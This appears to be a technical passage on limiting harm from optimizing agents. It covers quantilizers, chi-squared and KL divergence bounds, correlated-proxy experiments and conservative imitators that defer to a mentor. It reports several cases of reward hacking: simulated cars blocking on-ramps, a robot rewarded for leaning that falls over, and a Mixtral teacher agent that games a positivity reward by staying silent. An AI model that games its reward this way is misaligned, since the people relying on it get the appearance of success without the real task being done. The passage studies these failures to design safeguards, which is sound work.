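Choosing among whole plans also raises the score less than choosing at each step. If each step's score is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the baseline, ten steps score 5 on average. Choosing from the best tenth of actions at every step raises this average to 9.5, while choosing from the best tenth of whole plans raises it only to about 6.6. MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

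### A cap from the average departure

A designer can also limit how far the agent departs from the baseline on average. Let $\mu_0(x)$ be the share of its discounted time that the baseline spends on each combination $x$ of state and action, and $\mu(x)$ the agent's share. The chi-squared divergence between them is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_x \mu_0(x)\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\mu_0(x)} - 1\right)^2$$

It is infinite if the agent ever does something the baseline never does. Let $c(x)$ be a cost per step and $\bar c$ its average under the baseline. Both sets of shares sum to 1, so subtracting $\bar c$ from every cost leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

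$$\sum_x \big(\mu(x)-\mu_0(x)\big)\,c(x) = \sum_x \mu_0(x)\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\mu_0(x)}-1\right)\big(c(x)-\bar c\big) \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}_0(c)}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_0(c)$ is the variance of the cost under the baseline. Suppose the floor is ruined for one step in 1,000 under the baseline, again with $h = 100$. The average cost is 0.1 per step and the standard deviation is about 3.2. A divergence of 0.01 then allows at most 0.32 of extra cost per step, and a divergence of 1 allows 3.2.

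For rare harm, the quantilizer's limit on each option gives a stronger guarantee than a limit on divergence. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer's divergence is at most 9. The formula then allows up to 9.5 of extra cost, while the quantilizer's own theorem allows at most 0.9.

### Why a small Kullback–Leibler divergence is not enough

Developers of language models usually limit a different measure. They first train a model to predict text, and then train it further on a reward learned from human ratings, with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the first model:

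$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x \mu(x)\,\log\frac{\mu(x)}{\mu_0(x)}$$

The logarithm makes this a weak defence against rare disasters. If the agent makes a disaster a million times as likely, the logarithm of that ratio is only about 14.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for any heavy-tailed quantity, some behaviour gives it an arbitrarily high average with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the baseline. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a high value falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper addresses errors in the reward, but the theorem applies equally to an omitted cost.

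Suppose the baseline's cost exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ for every $t \ge 1$. The cost then has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. The table shows how an agent can add about 100 to the average cost by making costs above $t$ more likely.

| Threshold $t$ | Baseline's chance | Agent's chance | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $10^{-12}$ | 0.0067 | 0.14 | $4 \times 10^{7}$ |
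| $10^6$ | $10^{-18}$ | 0.000067 | 0.002 | $4 \times 10^{9}$ |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-24}$ | 0.00000067 | 0.00003 | $4 \times 10^{11}$ |

The agent needs almost no KL divergence from the baseline to cause the rarer and larger disaster. Limiting the chi-squared divergence prevents all of this, since a divergence of 1 allows an extra cost of at most 0.87. But even the chi-squared bound gives no limit if the cost has infinite variance under the baseline.

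A small KL divergence does limit the extra damage when the distribution of damage has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that average damage then stays bounded and approaches the baseline's as the divergence goes to zero. For example, if a trip can do at most $C$ of damage, Pinsker's inequality caps the extra expected damage at $C\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the worst outcome is a ruined floor worth 2,000 and the divergence is 0.01, the cap is about 141. But this bound requires the designer to estimate $C$, which the quantilizer did not.

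Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language models and found mostly light tails, even when they searched for high-scoring text. A language model that output the best text from this search in 1% of cases would have had a KL divergence of over 13 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), for a gain in reward of less than 0.03. But these tests measured reward model scores, and the damage a machine can do in an office or a market may be distributed quite differently. The theorem also shows only that a KL limit permits such behaviour, not that training will produce it.

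### Experiments with correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared divergence to limit the damage from an incomplete reward. They require the stated and the true reward to have a correlation $r > 0$ in the states and actions of the baseline. Measure each gain over the baseline in standard deviations, writing $G_R$ for the gain on the stated reward and $G_U$ for the true one. They prove that

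$$G_U \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(G_R - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

This follows from splitting the stated reward into $r$ times the true reward and a remainder with variance $1 - r^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound limits how much of the stated gain can come from the remainder. If $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, a stated gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five simulated settings. In the traffic simulation, the stated reward was average speed. Without a limit, the controlled cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which speeds up the traffic already on the motorway but makes everyone else wait. The stated reward in the pandemic simulation left out the political damage from lockdowns, and the one in the glucose control simulation put more weight on the price of insulin than on the patient's health. The table shows median true rewards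 over five training runs, where higher is better. The fourth column shows results when the limit applies to how the agent's choice of actions differs from the baseline's, and the fifth shows results when it applies to the difference in the resulting states and actions.

| Setting | Baseline | No limit | KL limit on actions | Chi-squared limit on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
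| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

In every setting, optimizing without a limit did worse than the baseline. Limiting the divergence of states and actions avoided this and recovered most of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but little of it in the pandemic setting. For the chatbot, limiting actions and limiting states are equivalent.

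The glucose results show why similar actions may not be enough. A controller that gives slightly less insulin than the baseline each time always acts much like it, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on actions alone can guarantee a minimum true reward.

These results use the best strength of each limit, which no one could have chosen this way without knowing the true reward. The theorem is similarly hard to apply, because $r$ depends on the true reward. Suppose the stated reward has a standard deviation of 0.3 under the baseline and is unrelated to the ruined floor from the earlier example. Its correlation with the full evaluation is then only about 0.09. To guarantee any improvement, the agent would need to achieve more than 99.5% of the largest stated gain that its divergence allows.

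### Using the guarantee with an abstract model

The quantilizer's bound holds however the options are ranked, so a planner can rank them with an abstract model. Suppose an office keeps records of a trusted robot's coffee runs, listing every action, including any wiping of the wheels. The planner draws ten runs at random and scores them in the eight-state model, and the coffee robot repeats the best one. The model leaves out the floor, but the expected damage to the floor is at most ten times the baseline's.

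The abstract model still gives a guarantee on the stated objective. Its transitions are exact and its rewards are off by at most 0.1 per step, so its estimate of each run's score on $R$ is off by at most 2. The chosen run is therefore at most 4 worse on $R$ than the best of the ten.

This works only if the robot carries out each run in full. If the planner copies only the parts of a run that its model represents, it may leave out the wiping.

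For the same reason, a designer has to measure closeness to the baseline on real behaviour. Suppose the baseline always wipes its wheels, and a second policy waits for one step instead and then crosses the street. Both spend the same time in each of the eight abstract states, so the divergence measured over those states is zero. Yet the second policy does about $18h$ of damage and the baseline does none. In a model that includes the wheels and the floor, the divergence is infinite. Merging states can reduce the divergence but never increase it, so a small divergence between merged states does not show that the real one is small.

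Comparing actions as well would distinguish a robot that wipes its wheels from one that waits, but if the records list all wiping as "wipe", it would not show whether a robot used a mat or the carpet.

### What the baseline has to provide

The guarantee limits the agent's harm to a multiple of the baseline's harm, so the baseline must do little harm where the agent will work. A route that was harmless in an office with bare floors may cross a rug in the next office, which makes the baseline's harm, and therefore the limit, much larger.

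Rare disasters are the hardest part of the baseline to check. If the baseline has run 1,000 times without a disaster, its true disaster rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer's rate could then be ten times that, or about 3%.

Harm from several machines acting together can exceed the limit, just as harm from several steps can. Suppose ten robots each independently take the same lift one time in ten under the baseline, and the lift fails if all ten enter at once. If taking the lift saves time, and each robot chooses from the best tenth of its own baseline plans, all ten will take it. The designer could keep the factor at 10 by applying the rule once to the fleet's joint plan, but would have to control the whole fleet.

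A baseline that does well overall may also do more harm than it seems to. Suppose 90% of its plans have an unlisted benefit of 1 and the other 10% do unlisted harm of 9, for an average of zero. If the harmful plans rank highest, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks only those and loses 9 each time. The theorem still holds, because the baseline's average harm was 0.9 before counting the benefits. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves that there is no guarantee if the unlisted benefits can be arbitrarily large, since they can then offset any amount of harm in the baseline's average.

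The Cauchy–Schwarz bound applies to the stated reward as well as to harm, so a small divergence also means a small gain on the task. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its baseline to about the same extent that it is more capable.

Carey's experiments give some idea of the trade-off. He compared quantilizers with imitation and with full optimization of a flawed reward in three simulated games. In one, a robot meant to walk was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and the optimizer learned to fall over. The quantilizers beat the optimizer in all three games. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer also did much better than imitation at walking, but in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these two was pinball, the only game in which the guarantee held in theory. The quantilizers learned to approximate the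 best fraction of the baseline from samples alone, which may have added errors.

*when to use quantilization* suggests quantilization for tasks where doing slightly better than a person is enough, and where people put everything important into either the objective or their demonstrations. The second condition is more plausible than a complete objective, since a teacher may forget to mention a possible mistake but should not often make it while demonstrating. The essay leaves open whether many useful tasks meet both conditions.

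### When the baseline is a learned imitation

Designers seldom have complete recorded plans for every situation, so they train a model to imitate trusted people and use that model as the baseline. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to the model's behaviour without staying close to that of the people it imitates.

Suppose a colleague always wipes muddy wheels, but an imitation of the colleague leaves them muddy one time in 1,000 because its training data can't rule that out. The colleague's KL divergence from the imitation is about 0.001, and an agent that copies the imitation exactly has a divergence of zero from it. But the agent's divergence from the colleague is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the colleague never does. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that samples from the imitation could leave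 the wheels muddy ten times as often, or one time in 100.

The problem is worst in new situations, where a careful imitator has to allow for many kinds of human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours those with short programs. They prove that an agent can switch to nearly the best policy for its stated objective after an unprecedented event, with only a limited KL divergence from the imitator. This divergence depends mainly on the length of the program needed to describe the objective and the event, not on whether people would ever behave that way. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple events without precedent keep occurring.

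They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive a simulated student's replies sounded. A KL budget limited how far the agent could move from the original model's behaviour over the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. Once both sides are silent, staying silent uses very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent learned to stay silent only part of the time. In comparisons judged by another language model, the original teacher was rated better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

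Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student. So the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agent was silent even more often, although its divergence per word was lower.

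### Asking when possible worlds disagree

The proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible models of the person. If one model assigns a 1% chance to leaving the wheels muddy and another assigns zero, the imitator uses zero. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person to choose.

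If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overstates the chance that the person would take an action. An agent's KL divergence from the person is then at most its divergence from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. The quantilizer's bound carries over too, because if it takes an action with at most $1/q$ times the imitator's probability, that is also at most $1/q$ times the person's probability. The imitator asks for help less and less often over time, but it can't act without help if its models disagree completely.

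*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies similar caution to models of the world. The agent collects world-models, starting with the most plausible, until their combined probability under its beliefs reaches a threshold such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. To decide whether to let a mentor choose the action instead, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor would earn more in that world than the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is zero.

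Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the chance of it asking the mentor falls to zero. If the agent is pessimistic enough, then with high probability it will also never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if nobody specified that event in advance. Past experience can't rule out that something new will lead to zero reward for ever, so a pessimistic agent avoids novelty or leaves it to the mentor.

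Neither method is practical yet, because both require intractable calculations over very large sets of models. The protection against new events also requires the true world to be among the agent's models, and it doesn't stop the robot from repeating a spill the mentor once caused. In the later paper, Cohen and colleagues define an event as a set of possible histories of actions and observations. So if a robot's records are the same whether its wheels were muddy or clean, no such event separates the trips that ruin the floor from those that don't.
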